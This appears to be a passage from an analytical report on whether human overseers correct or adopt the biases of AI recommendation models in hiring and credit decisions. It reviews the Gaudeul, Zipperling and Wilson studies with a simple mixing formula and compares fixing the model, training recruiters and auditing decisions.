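Suppose professionals favour women by 8.4 points and accept 10% of contrary advice. The discriminatory model always recommends the man when two applicants are otherwise alike, a gap of 100 points in favour of men. The final gap is then 0.9 × 8.4 − 0.1 × 100, or 2.4 points in favour of men. Even a low acceptance rate can reverse a modest preference if the model is extreme enough. With a fair model, which has no gap, the professionals would still favour women by 7.6 points.

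The reported results match the first calculation better than the second. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, reports that the preference for women disappeared when the model was fair and became a preference for men when it was discriminatory. The main analysis in the 2025 report is more cautious about the discriminatory model, stating that both models reduced the preference for women, with a reversal among male participants.

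Participants rarely followed the fair model, so it should not have removed their preference for women altogether. They might have ignored gender because they were told that the model minimised its influence, or the change might be due to chance. The significance level of the original 8.4-point gap implies a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points. If the estimate with the fair model is equally uncertain, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 5 or 6 points, so even a fall from 8.4 to zero would not be statistically significant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the fair model reduced gender bias.

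The nationality results are closer to what the formula predicts. With 10% acceptance, the fair model would reduce the German professionals' gap only from about 13 points to 11, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that it left their bias unchanged. The discriminatory model lowered Italian applicants' chances, especially when the person choosing was Italian. Italian participants had shown no preference for Germans without the model.

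Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair model could help a biased person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would solve 7 sums and a man 6, and a recruiter hires the woman only if she seems at least 2 sums better. If the recruiter judges ability badly, he may overestimate her lead and hire her by mistake. With accurate predictions, he always hires the man. The experiment showed no sign of this effect, as participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions. But this was not a strong test, because participants seldom followed the advice and so it could have little effect on how they discriminated.

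### Company interests and self-reports

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals. Most saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One asked whose perspective the model should take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

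Most participants in the experiment would have earned more money by following the model. People who cared only about performance would have followed both models far more often than these professionals did, and the discriminatory one most of all. Loyalty to the employer therefore doesn't explain the experiment's results, though it could make overseers tolerate a biased but profitable model at work.

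Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were not informative. Those who said they had relied on the model followed its recommendations no more often than those who said they had not. Participants with the discriminatory model also rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair model, although the researchers had told them what it did.

### Models that share a person's bias

Even if people accept fair and biased models equally often on average, biased people might follow biased models and fair-minded people fair ones. Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, which reports two experiments with 140 laypeople each. One used the Adult data, with high income standing in for creditworthiness. The other used COMPAS data and asked participants to predict whether each person would reoffend.

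For each of ten people, participants made a judgement, saw a recommendation and then made a final decision. Half of the profiles were of men and half of women. One set of recommendations gave the favourable label to 40% of both sexes, while the other gave it to 60% of men and 20% of women. Both sets were 80% accurate. Some participants also saw which features mattered most to the model, but this did not significantly change how fair they thought it was.

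The main measure compares the model's acceptance rates with the participant's rates before any advice:

rate alignment = 1 − ½ × (difference in rates for men + difference in rates for women),

where both differences are absolute. Participants with higher rate alignment overrode the model less in both experiments. If the regressions use the usual log-odds scale, raising alignment from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the odds of an override by about 30% for credit and 41% for parole. Participants with higher alignment also rated the model as fairer.

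Zipperling and colleagues conclude that people override a model less when its gender bias matches their own. However, rate alignment also depends on how similar the person and the model are in leniency. If a person approves 80% of both men and women and a model approves 40% of both, neither has a gender gap, but their rate alignment is only 0.6.

Rate alignment is also mathematically tied to how often participants override the model. If a participant approves four of the five men and the model approves two, they must disagree about at least two men. When the groups are the same size, the smallest possible share of disagreements equals 1 − rate alignment. A participant who ignored the model completely would therefore override it more often when alignment was low, even without noticing any bias.

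A second measure avoids the problem of leniency by comparing only the gaps between men and women:

gap alignment = 1 − ½ × |model's gap − participant's gap|.

Gap alignment did not significantly predict overrides in either experiment. The evidence therefore shows that people override a model more when they disagree with it more, but not that a mismatch in gender bias is the reason. A better test would use only the cases where the participant and the model initially disagreed, and compare how often participants deferred to a model that shared their bias with how often they deferred to one that did not.

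### The effect on group outcomes

Gap alignment did predict how far the final gap was from the model's. When alignment rose by 0.1, the distance between the two gaps fell by about 10 percentage points in the credit experiment and 6 in the parole experiment. Zipperling and colleagues infer that a fair model has less influence on people whose own bias is different.

Random acceptance would produce the same relationship. Under the mixing formula,

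distance between final gap and model's gap = 2 × (1 − q) × (1 − gap alignment).

If q is 0.5 for everyone, raising alignment by 0.1 reduces the distance by 10 points, as in the credit experiment. A person who favours men by 20 points and accepts half of a fair model's contrary advice still favours them by 10 points. That person ends up further from the model than someone who started with a gap of 4 points and accepted the same share of advice.

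The participants' initial gaps are also uncertain, because each compares only five men with five women. Someone who approved half of all applicants regardless of gender would still show an average absolute gap of about 25 points by chance. Some gaps may also reflect real differences between the men's and women's profiles.

### Biased recommendations in résumé screening

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), people followed biased advice much more closely than the Commission's professionals did. The 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read five résumés and select three candidates for interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student and cultural associations indicated whether they were white, Black, Asian or Hispanic.

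A language model wrote the work histories, and the researchers used only those that human raters had judged to be similar in quality. They also simulated the recommendations, so that they could control the bias:

- **None or neutral:** participants saw no advice, or advice that favoured neither group.
- **Moderate bias:** the recommendations favoured one group about as often as real language models had done in a screening test. For well-paid jobs, the rate at which those models favoured white candidates ranged from 61% to 84%, depending on the comparison group.
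- **Severe bias:** all recommended candidates came from one group.

Some of the biased recommendations matched common stereotypes about race and status, and others went against them.

Participants selected white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. With biased advice, they favoured whichever group the model favoured in up to 90% of scenarios. If they would have favoured each group half the time without advice, 90% corresponds to a q of 0.8, compared with about 0.1 in the Commission's experiment.

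The University of Washington press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people followed severely biased advice around 90% of the time, rather than nearly always. It suggests that even if people can recognise such bias, awareness is not enough to cancel it out. People may also have rejected the remaining advice because they disagreed about individual candidates, without noticing any bias.

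The design made the advice easy to follow, because the candidates were about equally qualified and participants had little reason to prefer anyone the model had not recommended. The Commission's participants, by contrast, saw differences in education, income and interview scores, had money at stake and knew whether their model discriminated. Professional experience may explain less of the difference between the studies, since Wilson and colleagues found that previous experience with hiring or AI did not change how people responded. The 90% is therefore best read as an estimate for choices between similar candidates.

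### Correcting the model or the overseer

An employer that finds a gap in its hiring decisions can try to correct the model or the people who use it. Under the mixing formula, the better remedy depends on how much of the model's advice those people accept. In the table's hypothetical case, recruiters favour men by 10 points and the model favours them by 40.

| Contrary advice accepted | Gap with no correction | After removing the model's gap | After removing the recruiters' gap |
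|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 points | 9 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 34 points | 2 points | 32 points |

The evidence for correcting the model is stronger. Wilson and colleagues compared neutral and biased recommendations, and participants who received neutral ones selected candidates of different races at equal rates. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias and take measures to reduce it.

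An employer that corrects a biased model might lose some performance if its staff follow the new advice. The Commission's fair model recommended recruits who solved 3.6 fewer sums than those the discriminatory model recommended. Correcting the model also leaves the recruiters' own preferences in place, and a fair model can still widen a gap if people follow it selectively, as the Virginia simulation showed.

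Training could reduce recruiters' own preferences or make them more willing to reject a biased model. The Commission's experiment is evidence against relying on a simple warning for the second purpose, since participants who knew that their model discriminated followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a more encouraging earlier experiment, in which evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased model. However, the researchers had not taught them this awareness, so the result may not carry over to people who have simply attended a course.

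Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status, and many employers use similar tests in courses on unconscious bias. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job by up to 13%. This helps against a model that reinforces stereotypes, but it could add to the bias of a model that already favours candidates who do not fit them. The participants also began screening straight after the test, whereas a recruiter might take a course once a year.

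Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend that organisations record why people override a model, review those overrides for bias and audit the final decisions, though the experiment did not test any of these measures. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also proposes showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

Monitoring final decisions would catch bias from either source, including bias that overseers are unaware of or unwilling to report. Reviewing only the overrides would miss cases where a recruiter accepts a discriminatory recommendation. But one recruiter's decisions will rarely provide enough data to detect bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference as large as the 8.4 points in the Commission's experiment, an employer would need about 1,100 choices between similar men and women. Most employers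 would have to pool the decisions of many recruiters, which could show a shared preference but not which recruiters were responsible for it.
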